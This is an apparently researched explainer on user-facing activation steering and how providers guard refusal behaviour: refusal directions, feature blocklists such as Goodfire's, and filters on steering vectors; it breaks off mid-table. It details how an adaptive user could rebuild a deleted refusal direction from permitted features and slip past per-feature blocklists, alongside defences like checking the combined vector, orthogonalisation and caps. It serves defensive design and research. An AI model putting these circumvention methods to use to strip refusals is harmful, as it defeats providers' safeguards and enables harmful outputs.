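# Blocking refusal features and filtering users' steering vectors

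## How users steer a model and where refusal sits in its activations

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding to the numbers it computes as it runs. The user doesn't change the model's weights, which are the parameters set by training. Increasing one quantity can make the model dwell on a topic or agree with its user more readily, and decreasing it has roughly the opposite effect. Researchers use the method to study models, and a few companies have offered it to outsiders as a control alongside the written prompt.

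Chat models are also trained to refuse harmful requests, and these refusals depend on the same activations that steering changes. A company that lets outsiders steer its model may therefore be letting them steer its refusals. To protect the refusals, it can hide some of the controls, reject or clean some of the inputs, limit their strength, or test them before use. An adaptive user knows or guesses the restriction and chooses inputs to get around it. How well these defenses work against such a user depends on what the interface lets the user choose and see.

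### The residual stream and the steering rule

A transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. For every token, the model keeps a list of d numbers, called activations. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. In Llama-3-8B, a small open model Meta released in 2024, d is 4,096. A list of d numbers is also an arrow in a space of d dimensions. Steering works because some directions in that space correspond to things a person can name, such as a topic or a tone.

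To steer, one adds a further arrow to the list:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation at some layer and token, v is the steering vector, and α is the steering coefficient, a single number that sets how far to push h. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form of the rule, with one fixed v for every steered token.

Suppose a toy model with d = 3 has activation h = (2, −1, 3) at some token, and the user picks v = (0.6, 0, −0.8), which has length 1. With α = 2 the new activation is (2 + 1.2, −1 + 0, 3 − 1.6) = (3.2, −1, 1.4). With α = −2 it is (0.8, −1, 4.6). All later layers then compute from the altered activation as though the earlier layers had produced it. Whether α = 2 is large depends on the length of the activations, so papers often state α as a multiple of their average length, or norm. If the average norm at this layer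 is 4, α = 2 is half the norm.

### Where steering vectors come from

The commonest way to make a steering vector is to contrast two sets of prompts. Li and colleagues use a method by the name of Contrastive Activation Addition. They take a multiple-choice question in which one answer shows some trait, sycophancy for instance, and the other shows its opposite. They run the model on the question twice, with texts that are identical up to the answer letter at the end, and record the activation at that letter each time. Subtracting one from the other cancels whatever the two texts have in common. The average of these differences over many questions is the steering vector:

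v = average of [h(question with trait answer) − h(question with opposite answer)]

The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets, including any the researcher didn't want. It also requires access to the model's activations. For a closed model, only the provider has that access unless it shares the activations.

A second source of directions is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Each direction in the set is a feature, and the whole set is the SAE's dictionary. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, which the interpretability company published in September 2024, sets out a typical case. Goodfire collected activations from layer 19 of the chat version of Llama-3-8B while the model processed a public collection of chat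 conversations. The SAE's encoder turns each activation into a much longer list of feature values, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list. Training penalises two quantities at once: the squared error of the rebuilt activation, and the sum of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. In symbols:

h = b + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + ε

Each wᵢ is a feature's direction, aᵢ is the amount of that feature at this token, b is a constant, and ε is the error term, the part of the activation the SAE failed to rebuild.

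If a user raises the amount of feature i by δ, the new activation is h + δwᵢ. This is the steering rule with wᵢ as the vector and δ as the coefficient, so a slider on a feature is a steering vector that the provider has made in advance. The error term does not change, as Goodfire points out, so the edit leaves anything the SAE did not capture unaltered. A direction that the SAE never learned has no feature or label of its own, so a provider that wants to block it has no dictionary entry to remove.

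The labels are approximate too. Goodfire gave another language model, Claude, examples of text on which each feature was active and asked it what the examples had in common. The company reports that this works well for many features but poorly for many of the most influential ones, because these often fire on punctuation or on the special tokens that structure a chat. Claude then tends to describe the token and miss what the feature represents about its context. A label is therefore better evidence of when a feature is active than of what happens when someone turns it up.

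A model's own neurons are another source of ready-made directions, besides SAEs. Researchers usually justify SAEs by superposition, the hypothesis that networks pack more concepts than they have neurons into overlapping patterns, which must first be untangled. Cammarata disputes this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from Goodfire, and argues that a network's neurons are mostly legible. Each neuron in a transformer's feed-forward layers adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried those vectors in open-weight models and found that they steer behaviour about as well as trained methods do. Somebody who holds the weights can therefore get usable directions without an SAE.

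### The refusal direction

The same subtraction that yields a vector for sycophancy yields one for refusal. Researchers run a chat model on a set of harmful requests and on a set of harmless ones, record the activation at the end of each prompt, before the model has written a word of its answer, and take the difference of the two averages:

r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

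With this sign r points towards refusal. Some papers use the opposite sign, and one has to check before comparing their numbers.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) introduced the claim that a single direction of this kind governs refusal, based on a study of 13 open-source chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. The difference between the averages would be weak evidence by itself, since harmful and harmless requests also differ in subject matter and vocabulary. The paper became influential because two interventions showed that changing the direction changes whether a model refuses. Erasing it from the residual stream largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them start refusing harmless ones.

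Erasing and adding are different operations, and the difference matters for what an interface permits. Suppose r in the toy model has the unit vector (0, 0, 1), along the third axis. The activation (2, −1, 3) has a component of 3 along r. Erasing sets that component to zero, whatever its value, and gives (2, −1, 0). Adding the earlier steering vector v = (0.6, 0, −0.8) at α = 2 only lowers the component from 3 to 1.4. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align regardless of length, from −1 (opposite) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (same). For v and r it is −0.8. A provider can compute this number before the model runs to check whether a vector will push against refusal, and the result doesn't depend on the user's purpose in making v.

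The 2024 result is now out of date. Later work found more refusal directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, reports geometrically distinct ones for 11 kinds of refusal. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) report that refusal in one reasoning model also depends on the chain of thought, the working the model writes out before its answer. Li and colleagues still use the difference of means, but they treat the resulting vector as a tractable proxy for the model's refusal direction, which is a sensible way to regard any r that a provider computes for a filter.

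Researchers measure how much an intervention weakens refusal by giving the model a fixed set of harmful requests and calculating the share it answers. This share is the harmful compliance rate, called the attack success rate in many papers.

### Three kinds of interface

A provider can let users steer a model in several ways, which differ both in what users control and in what they learn.

| Interface | What the user chooses | What the user learns | Restrictions that can act on it |
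|---|---|---|---|
| Sliders on labelled features | Which features to move, in which direction and how far | Feature labels and the resulting text | A feature blocklist; a cap on strength; a filter on the combined vector |
| Upload of arbitrary vectors | All d numbers of v, and the coefficient | The resulting text, and whether the provider accepted the vector | A projection filter; orthogonalisation; a cap; a test before serving |
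| Editing with read access | Any change to the activations, including one that varies from token to token | The activations themselves, on prompts of the user's choice | Checks on each edit as the model runs; limits on who gets access |

Sliders are the most familiar way for users to steer a model. Guide Labs, a company that builds models for interpretability, opened a slider tool to invited users in June 2026. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a user asks about the fauna of Africa, searches for "marine" and amplifies the concept "Marine Sea Life", and the answer turns to fish. Suppressing the concept "Person-Role Nouns" makes a description of a computer scientist gender-neutral. Guide Labs built these concepts into the model during training instead of extracting them afterwards with an SAE, but users control them in much the same way.

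The user of such an interface never sees the d numbers behind a label. An adaptive user works from the available labels, the text the model returns, and missing features, since the provider may have removed an obvious concept if a search for it returns nothing. The obvious restriction is a feature blocklist, the set of features that a provider deletes from the dictionary before users can see or steer them. But moving two sliders sends the model δ₁w₁ + δ₂w₂, a direction that may resemble neither label, and a provider that has vetted features one at a time has not vetted that sum. The provider could vet it, since it knows every wᵢ and can calculate the combined vector before applying it.

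When users upload their own vectors, there is no feature dictionary for a blocklist to act on, so the provider has to judge the vector itself. A projection filter rejects a vector v if its overlap with a blocked direction exceeds a threshold; orthogonalisation subtracts the overlapping component and applies the rest. Users have more freedom than with sliders but, at first, less knowledge. Making a vector by contrasting activations requires access to those activations, which this interface does not provide. Guessing a useful vector in thousands of dimensions is unlikely to work, and a vector from another model does not transfer directly, because the same coordinates generally have different meanings in separately trained models. For uploads to be of much use, the provider would probably have to publish some directions or compute vectors from prompts that users submit. An adaptive user could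 learn something about the activation space from either service, and also from the filter, since each rejection hints at where the blocked region lies. Silently removing the blocked component reveals less, although a user may still notice that the effect is weaker than expected.

A user with read access can record activations on chosen prompts, compute a refusal direction with the published formula, and then know about as much about the blocked direction as the provider does. This user's edits are also harder to screen, because erasing a component means subtracting a different amount at each token, so there is no single v to inspect in advance. The provider would have to compare the activation before and after each edit while the model runs, or else rely on choosing its users carefully and logging what they do.

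There are still serious reasons to grant access this deep. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for dangerous behaviour, argues that external evaluators need it because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. It cites the steering in alignment evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos Preview as an example of what such access permits. Bucknall and Trager, in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, had earlier proposed that providers use an interface to give outside researchers the minimum access their work requires. Filtering users' steering vectors is one way to limit access to that minimum.

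### Closed weights and public weights

All of these restrictions are code that runs on the provider's servers, between the user's request and the model. If the weights are public, a user can download the model and run it without that code. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* (2026), a developer's write-up, describes downloading about 17 gigabytes of Steerling-8B, the base version of the model behind the Guide Labs product, and adjusting its concepts on a local machine. Goodfire's hosted steering service, now closed, also ran on open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B. A filter on such a service keeps the company's servers from producing harmful text, but a determined user with some time, hardware and skill can avoid it by running the model elsewhere. If the weights are closed, the interface is the only authorised route to the activations, so the filter largely determines what an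 outsider can do with them. Attacks through the prompt remain possible in both cases.

Very few closed-model providers have tried letting users steer their models. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) recounts an experiment in which turning up one feature of Claude 3 Sonnet made the model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. By July 2024 the company was taking applications for a Beta Steering API, an experimental service through which selected developers could steer "a subset of Claude's internal features". The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek* reported the offer at the time. Besides limiting which features developers could steer, Anthropic required applicants to agree not to use steering to cause harm or to bypass Claude's ethical training, and it reserved the right to monitor their use and revoke access for any reason. It is unclear whether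 the service still runs.

No provider of a closed frontier model appears to offer steering to the general public in late 2026. The nearest equivalent is access under contract for vetted specialists. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Under one of them, Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models from within the company, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Their findings go mainly to OpenAI's own staff. Experiments on how steering affects refusal have mostly had to use open-weight models, so a provider designing a filter for a closed model has to assume that the geometry of refusal is similar there.

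## Removing harmful and refusal features from the dictionary users see

A provider applies a feature blocklist once, before anyone starts steering, so users see a dictionary with some features already removed. This takes little work and is easy to explain. Its value depends on whether the provider removed the right features, and the easiest way to choose them is by their labels.

### How a provider builds a blocklist

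The provider first trains an SAE on the model's activations. The training text largely determines which features the dictionary contains. Some of the chats Goodfire used contain violent or criminal content, and some of the resulting features represent that content.

A language model then labels the features, since a dictionary of tens of thousands is too large to label by hand. The provider compares the labels, and preferably the texts they are based on, with a list of banned categories. A content classifier or a second language model can do most of this comparison, and a person can check the doubtful cases. The provider then deletes the flagged features and decides who, if anyone, may regain access to them.

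Deletion changes the controls and leaves the model as it was. If the provider deletes feature 2, the model still computes the same activation h, and that feature's term in the SAE's sum moves into the error term ε:

h = b + a₁w₁ + a₃w₃ + … + ε′, where ε′ = ε + a₂w₂

Steering does not change the error term, so no single slider now pushes the activation along w₂. The model still uses that direction whenever the subject comes up, and a user may be able to approximate it by combining permitted features.

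The deletion also has to cover every way users can find or set a feature. Goodfire's *Quickstart*, a guide for developers, lists three ways to find one: searching labels, automatically choosing features and strengths from a short description, and comparing two sets of text. Another tool showed which features were active in a given conversation. If a provider hid only a feature's label, the tools that work from activations could still reveal the feature. Developers could also save their edits to a file and send them with later requests, so the server has to check the features named in every request as well as those it shows in search results.

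### Goodfire's moderation from 2024 to 2026

The best-documented case is Goodfire's September 2024 preview, which gave the public a chat window for Llama-3-8B with adjustable features. Before opening it, Goodfire filtered out "a significant portion of harmful features". It also filtered the sample texts that illustrated features, the messages users typed and the answers the model gave. Because the filters on messages and answers work on text, they can catch a harmful answer whichever features the user has adjusted. Safety researchers could write to Goodfire to request the removed features.

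On 23 December 2024 Goodfire launched Ember, an API that let developers steer Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B from their own programs. In *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*, McGrath says the company removed features associated with harmful or dangerous content, explicit material, and malicious behaviours. He does not explain how the company matched features to these categories. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* reports that the company removed about 30% of the features for the 8B model and 3.5% of those for the 70B model.

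These percentages are a poor measure of how much harmful material the dictionaries held, because both include dead features, which almost never activate on any text and which a provider would want to delete anyway. Goodfire trained both SAEs on the same collection of chats, so it would be odd for the smaller model to have almost nine times the share of harmful features. Dead features probably explain much of the gap, but the company gave no breakdown. Most of the harmful features related to graphic descriptions of criminal content, which Goodfire traced to the chat data. It considered the underlying models too weak for open SAEs to add meaningfully to dangers such as biological weapons, so the blocklist was mainly a form of content moderation.

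Goodfire then released the SAEs for both models openly on 10 January 2025. The model cards for both SAEs state that "Toxic features were removed prior to the release of this SAE", but *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* does not mention any filtering. On both cards, Goodfire offers the removed features to safety researchers on request, but it does not specify whether they are the same features it removed from the API.

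Goodfire marked its demo and API as deprecated in February 2026, but in September 2026 it still listed both SAEs for download on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where it had last updated the files the day after the announcement. The files came without labels, which Goodfire supplied through the API's software. Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, has since produced its own automatic labels for one of them, the 70B SAE, which visitors could still search there in July 2026. Withholding labels therefore worked only until someone else wrote new ones. The deleted features are still absent from the files, but the models' weights are public, and anyone with enough computing power can train another SAE on them.

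### What a label describes

A blocklist built from labels relies on the assumption that the text which activates a feature shows what the feature does. An SAE handles these two matters with separate sets of numbers. Its encoder decides how active feature i is by comparing the activation with a detecting direction eᵢ:

aᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·h + cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is a constant, and the feature is off whenever the sum is negative. The labelling model reads texts for which this value is high, so the label describes what eᵢ detects. A slider adds a multiple of the decoder's direction wᵢ, and the model's later layers determine the effect. Training links eᵢ and wᵢ, because the decoder has to rebuild what the encoder detected. But training includes no check of what the model writes when someone adds wᵢ in an unusual context or amount.

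Goodfire's tests of its labels have the same limitation. The company gave a language model a label and asked it to tell text that activated the feature from text that did not. In a harder version, the other texts came from features with similar labels. A good score shows that the label describes the activating text well, but not that the slider works as the label suggests. Goodfire found that some features steered the model reliably while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. It suggested that this may be because the model spreads some features over several layers, so an edit at one layer changes only part of them. In the 70B model, Goodfire found clusters of features for finely distinguished types of behaviour, but it had not verified that their effects differed.

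Goodfire also admits that its labels often fail on influential features that fire on punctuation and special tokens. This makes refusals harder to protect, because researchers usually measure the refusal direction at the end of the prompt, where the chat format puts special tokens just before the answer begins. A feature that helps determine whether the model answers or refuses could well be most active there. Its label would then describe formatting, so a screen of the labels for criminal or explicit content would miss it.

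*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak et al., 2024) describes an early attempt to find refusal features. The researchers wanted to strengthen refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They took the features that were active while the model was refusing and kept those that made it refuse more when amplified, which many did not. They avoided choosing features by their labels because labels can fail to predict the effect of steering. One feature active during a refusal about making a weapon turned out to be about philosophy, and amplifying it made the model bring up Western philosophy in answer to unrelated questions.

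A provider could label its whole dictionary this way, by raising and lowering each feature and recording what changes. Goodfire suggested that labelling by effect might help with the features its own labels described badly. The obstacle is the amount of testing required. O'Brien and colleagues trained a fairly small SAE, with 24,576 features, and tested candidates on 250 prompts. To test every feature on that many prompts, once raised and once lowered, a provider would have to generate and grade about 12.3 million answers.

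Automatic graders can miss problems they aren't asked to check for. When Goodfire steered Llama 3.3 70B to talk like a pirate about the Andromeda Galaxy, Claude graded the answers on style and coherence but wasn't asked to check the facts. It still gave a high score at a steering strength where every factual claim was wrong. A grader that looks only for refusals would also miss other damage. A sensible compromise is to use labels to find features related to obviously harmful subjects, and save the resource-intensive tests for features that are active when the model refuses.

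### Features for harmful subjects and features for refusal

Even with perfect labels, the provider would still have to choose which features to ban. Turning up a feature for graphic violence makes the model write about violence. A refusal feature has no particular subject, and the danger comes from turning it down.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found evidence that models represent harmful subjects and refusal separately. They studied two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, on seven categories of harmful request. Some features affected refusal in every category, and others belonged to particular categories. Interfering with the shared features weakened refusal much more than interfering with the category-specific ones, which had little effect by themselves in Llama. They explain this by proposing that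 the category-specific features represent harmful subjects and feed into the shared features, which are closer to the refusal itself. They found only 7 shared features in Gemma and 10 in Llama, but a blocklist would probably need more, because their method kept only a short list of features for each category.

Goodfire's three published categories all cover harmful content and behaviour, so a provider could delete every feature in them and still leave the refusal features in place. Goodfire evidently kept at least one refusal feature. When it launched Ember, it advertised a defence that detected jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and responded by "turning up the model's refusal feature". It pointed developers to a worked example, so they could presumably use the feature too.

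Developers may want a more cautious model, which is a good reason to keep refusal features in the dictionary, but a slider usually moves both ways. Goodfire's preview allowed negative values, within a limit, so that users could block a feature. A provider could instead make a refusal feature adjustable upwards only. That would preserve the defence, though turning refusal up crudely makes the model less useful. At the stronger of the two settings that O'Brien and colleagues evaluated, Phi-3 Mini refused 96% of the unsafe prompts in one test set, up from 58%, but it also refused 68% of the safe ones, up from 6%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69% to 36%. Developers who turn refusal up would mostly be harming their own product, which is a smaller worry for the provider than developers turning it down.

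For harmful subjects, the opposite rule would let users turn a feature such as violence down but never up. This could still weaken refusals, because a model needs to recognise a harmful subject in order to refuse. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* traced the refusal direction back to features in earlier layers and found that, for a prompt about hugging, a "sexual content" feature had the most influence on whether the model refused. Someone who turns such a feature down for innocent reasons may also make the model less likely to recognise a request it should decline. The weak effect of category-specific features in Llama suggests that the risk is modest in that model, but a provider would have to test its own model.

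Goodfire often found "echo" features, several dictionary entries that seemed to activate on similar inputs. A provider that has found one refusal feature therefore needs to look for its echoes. Overlooking a single echo may do little harm, because suppressing a behaviour frequently took more than one of these features, although strengthening it normally took only one.

### The cost to researchers

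Researchers who study refusal need the features that a provider most wants to hide. For example, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) developed REINS to defend against harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks, such as a question about money laundering presented as advice on running a film's crowdfunding campaign. They found that earlier SAE methods, which often relied on a single set of features, did not reliably make the model refuse these requests. REINS suppresses the features that support the harmful answer and strengthens those that support a refusal, and it produced many more proper refusals in two small Qwen models. They could not have built it with a dictionary from which both groups of features had been removed.

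Upward-only sliders would have been enough for the refusal half of REINS, but they don't help with research on over-refusal, which is when a model declines harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. *Single Feature Tips the Balance*, a 2025 workshop paper, used SAE features to study and reduce over-refusal. A researcher correcting over-refusal has to make the model refuse less, which the provider is trying to prevent. The two uses differ in which requests the model ends up answering, and a blocklist can't detect that difference.

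A filtered dictionary can also mislead researchers who only want to observe the model. Since the deleted terms move into the error, the SAE reconstructs activations least accurately on the harmful prompts where those terms are large. A researcher studying why a model refused would see a large error and couldn't tell whether the provider had deleted a feature or the SAE had never learned it. The provider can avoid this by leaving some features visible but locked, though users would then be able to see which features it considers sensitive.

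Goodfire made exceptions for researchers. According to McGrath, they could apply by email and the company evaluated requests carefully, but he gives no criteria. Case-by-case review suits a small company with few applicants, but it is harder on students and independent researchers, who can't tell in advance whether a project will qualify. If a provider shares a feature's direction, which is a list of a few thousand numbers, the researcher can easily copy it and the provider has no technical means of getting it back. The provider could instead unlock the feature for one account on a hosted service, which would let the researcher adjust it with a slider without seeing the numbers and let the provider keep a record of its use.

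Researchers have other options for open-weight models. O'Brien and colleagues trained their own SAE, and Yeo and colleagues used public ones made by other groups, so a gap in one company's dictionary only delays researchers. If the provider of a closed model doesn't share its activations, they can do neither, and the exception becomes the only way to study the features the provider has removed.

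## Rebuilding a removed direction from the features that remain

Deleting a feature removes one slider, but a user can almost always combine other sliders to push the model in that feature's direction, because a dictionary has many more features than the residual stream has dimensions. Whether a user could do this in practice depends on how many sliders it takes, how far each one has to move, and whether the provider checks the combined steering vector.

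### Why the remaining features reach every direction

In the earlier toy model with three dimensions, the refusal direction r is (0, 0, 1). Suppose the provider deletes the feature that points exactly that way and keeps two others, w₁ = (1, 0, 0) and w₂ = (0.96, 0, 0.28). The first is perpendicular to r, and the second has a cosine similarity of only 0.28 with it. If a user raises w₂ by 1 and lowers w₁ by 0.96, the model receives

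w₂ − 0.96w₁ = (0, 0, 0.28)

which points straight along r. Moving both sliders the other way pushes the model away from refusal.

The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. A set of vectors spans a space if every vector in the space is a weighted sum of them, and d vectors are enough to span d dimensions so long as none is a weighted sum of the others. If the permitted features span the residual stream, then for any r at all there are weights for which

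r = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + …

with only permitted features on the right. To prevent this by deletion alone, the provider would have to remove features until all the rest lay in a flat slice of the space that excludes r.

Goodfire's deletions fell far short of that. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) report in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B has 65k features. If that means 65,536, there are 16 features for each of the model's 4,096 dimensions. Removing 30% of them, the share Goodfire reported, would leave about 45,900, or 11 per dimension. The 70B model has 8,192 dimensions, according to Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The weights file in Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* is 4.3 gigabytes, about the right size for a dictionary of 65,536 features. If it has that many, removing 3.5% would leave nearly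 eight per dimension.

The number of features alone doesn't guarantee that they span the space, since they could all lie in a smaller subspace. That would be surprising in a dictionary trained to rebuild varied activations, and a provider can check for it with a standard calculation. If the features do span the space, infinitely many combinations of them produce the same r, so no list of forbidden combinations could be complete.

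An SAE usually has many more features than the model's activations have dimensions, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) cautions that these features may not cover everything the model represents. Even if the SAE has no feature for a refusal direction, a user can still build that direction as a weighted sum of the features it does have. Without limits on how many sliders they can use or how strongly, users can therefore produce any vector they could upload.

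Finding the right weights is harder. To calculate them, a user needs the components of r and each wᵢ, and a slider interface shows neither. Anyone could get both for Goodfire's models, but someone who has downloaded the model doesn't need the company's sliders. On a closed model, an adaptive user would have to judge each attempt by the text it returns, and the provider could log the attempts.

### Small overlaps that add up

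The toy combination is inefficient. To push the model by 1 along r, the user has to move one slider by about 3.6 and the other by about 3.4 in the opposite direction, and most of that movement cancels out. Features that each point slightly towards r combine more efficiently.

Take k features of length 1 that are perpendicular to one another, each with a cosine of 0.05 to r, and add them in equal amounts. Each contributes 0.05 along r, so the sum has a component of 0.05k in that direction. By Pythagoras, the length of the sum is √k. Its cosine with r is therefore

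0.05k / √k = 0.05√k

Suppose the provider deletes every feature whose cosine with r exceeds 0.10. These features each have a cosine of 0.10 or less, so they all remain, but the sum of any five of them has a cosine with r above 0.10.

| Features added | Cosine with r if the features are perpendicular | Cosine with r if each pair has a cosine of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
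| 25 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 0.16 |

The last column shows how much the result depends on the features being perpendicular. When they overlap, their sum grows longer without gaining much along r, although a user who could choose unequal weights would do better than the table suggests. Some real features are nearly perpendicular. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added three features from a small Gemma model and got a vector of length 1.724, almost exactly the √3 that perpendicular features would give. Three features from a small Qwen model overlapped more, and their sum had a length of 1.91.

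An overlap of 0.05 is larger than most features would have by chance. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative. If the 45,900 features left in the 8B dictionary pointed in random directions, roughly 60 of them would have an overlap above 0.05 in magnitude. The sign doesn't matter when sliders move both ways. Trained features aren't random, so a provider has to measure the overlaps in its own dictionary.

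### Checking the sum

The model receives only the combined vector, u = δ₁w₁ + δ₂w₂ + …, so any combination of features that produces the same u has the same effect, regardless of their number or labels. The provider can compute u from the slider settings and compare it with r before running the model. This takes a few thousand multiplications for each blocked direction, which is negligible compared with the computation needed to generate text.

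Checking u blocks every attempt to rebuild a direction the provider knows. Any combination that rebuilds r has a high cosine with r by definition, so the check will find it however the user arrived at it. The check won't catch a direction the provider hasn't identified.

To work, the filter has to cover everything the user has changed. If the interface sets a feature to a chosen value instead of adding a fixed amount, the change differs from token to token, so the provider has to compute u while the model runs. If users can steer at several layers, small pushes at each may add up, so the provider has to consider them together. The provider also needs to limit the size of the push as well as its angle, because cosine ignores length. A long vector with a cosine of 0.09 can push as far along r as a short one that points directly along r.

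Orthogonalisation avoids the need to check features one at a time. If the provider subtracts from each feature its component along r, every remaining feature is perpendicular to r, and so is every sum of them. The provider could therefore do this once for the whole dictionary, before launch. However, every slider whose feature overlaps with r would behave a little differently from the feature the SAE learned.

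### How far the sliders can push

Even without a check on the sum, the interface limits what a user can do. If a user may move k features at once, and feature i may move by at most Mᵢ, then the largest possible push along r is

the sum of the k largest values of Mᵢ × |cosine of wᵢ with r|

for features of length 1. When sliders move only one way, the provider counts only the features whose permitted movement goes against refusal. It can then compare this maximum with the smallest push along r that raises the harmful compliance rate in its own tests. If the maximum is smaller, no combination of sliders can weaken refusal by that route.

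In its 2024 preview, Goodfire let users move each feature up or down by as much as its highest value in the texts used for labelling, so Mᵢ varied between features. Goodfire observed that special tokens often have very large activations and thought the features that fire on them might be large too. A feature with a large Mᵢ could contribute more to the total than one that points more directly at refusal.

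Suppose each feature can move by a tenth of the average activation norm and has an overlap of 0.05 with r. Ten mutually perpendicular features then push the activation along r by 5% of the norm, and 100 push it by 50%. But with 100 features, the user is adding a vector as long as the average activation, and most of it is perpendicular to r.

Limiting how many features a user can steer is therefore useful, though Goodfire described no such limit. In Goodfire's 8B dictionary, an average of 91 features are active at a token, so changing 100 at every token is a drastic edit. A limit of ten or twenty would still allow most ordinary uses, including Goodfire's AutoSteer, which chose several features and their weights from a description of the desired behaviour.

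Large combined edits also tend to damage the text, but the damage is hard to predict. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose three features in Qwen3-1.7B related to how the model talks about itself and abstract subjects. Suppressing any one of them left its answers on everyday tasks intact. Suppressing all three at the same strength turned recipes and tyre-changing instructions into grammatical sentences full of placeholder words. A strict detector found such text in 7 of 72 answers, but in only 6 of 2,400 when random vectors distorted the activations by the same amount, so the damage depends on more than the size of the edit. Common automatic checks, which look for loops and unusual lengths, found nothing wrong at some settings where vocabulary variety had fallen to a third of normal. A provider would be unwise to rely on incoherence as a safeguard, because it can't control where the damage starts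 or how much of a harmful answer survives.

### Redundant features

A removed direction is hardest for a user to rebuild when the remaining features overlap with it only by chance. But trained dictionaries also contain groups of features that represent nearly the same thing. If a provider deletes only some of the features in a group, the rest overlap with the removed direction much more than chance would produce.

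One cause is feature splitting, in which a wider dictionary uses several features to represent what a narrower one represents with a single feature. *Llama Scope* (2024), which introduced a public collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, lists dictionaries of up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet and 16 million for GPT-4. A provider at that scale would have far more split features to find than Goodfire did. O'Brien and colleagues used a relatively small SAE partly because it made the refusal features easier to identify.

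Absorption, a subtler problem, occurs when a general feature stops firing on some of its own cases because a more specific feature covers them. For example, a violence feature might not fire on the word "stabbing" because the stabbing feature's direction already includes the violence component. If the provider deletes the violence feature, part of its direction remains in the stabbing feature.

The "echo" features that Goodfire found may come from the training penalty on the sum of feature values. Two identical features at half strength incur the same penalty as one at full strength, so the penalty doesn't push the SAE to merge them. Goodfire suggested that suppression often required turning down several features because later computation in the model restores a feature when only that one is turned down.

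Refusal seems to be spread over a modest number of features. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, rebuilt the directions for 11 kinds of refusal, each from the roughly ten SAE features most associated with it. The average cosine between the rebuilt direction and the original ranged from 0.85 to 0.97. Ten well-chosen features therefore do better than 100 weakly overlapping ones, and deleting those ten removes by far the easiest way to rebuild r, but finding them all is difficult. Joad and colleagues found a small core of features shared by the different kinds of refusal and a long tail of features specific to one or a few. They also cite work by Prakash and colleagues on refusal features that stay inactive until someone suppresses earlier ones. A provider that looks only at which features are active during ordinary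 refusals would miss these.

The number of features that matter varies by model. In the small model studied in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the refusal direction splits into seven features, mostly for polite or official language, and only the one that produces the standard opening of a refusal has the causal effect. Another fires on 97% of refusals, but amplifying it never makes the model apologise. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) reports a related test on parts of the model instead of SAE features. In all four models, fewer than half of the parts accounted for most or all of the effect of steering refusal. In two of the models, the other parts alone could still produce 18% and 35% of the full effect.

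A provider can catch many redundant features by ranking every feature in the dictionary by its overlap with r, regardless of label. For instance, Neuronpedia lists a feature labelled "safety and well-being" in Goodfire's 70B dictionary. The label is no reason to delete the feature, which might have nothing to do with refusal, but a provider can compute its overlap with r in one line of arithmetic.

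### Evidence from a matched comparison

The best evidence on how well a rebuilt direction works comes from an experiment with another purpose. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested the common claim that changing a model's behaviour through SAE features causes less disturbance than steering along a single direction. They mainly used Gemma-2-9B, with a dictionary of about 16,000 features.

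They computed a refusal direction and ranked the features by cosine similarity to it. They then compared switching off the top-ranked features with steering against the refusal direction, when both changed the activations by the same amount. Each of the six test sets contained 160 harmful requests that the unmodified model had refused. An answer counted as harmful only if it was coherent and an automatic judge rated it unsafe. A second judge checked the main results.

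At first the features looked more efficient than the steering, producing 7 to 10 percentage points more harmful answers for the same total change. But the steering was spread thinly across every layer, while the features acted at only one. Luo and colleagues then repeated the comparison with everything at the same layer. They also added a condition directly relevant to the blocklist, steering along the closest approximation to the refusal direction that the top-ranked features could form.

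| Amount of change | Top features switched off | Direction rebuilt from those features | Original refusal direction |
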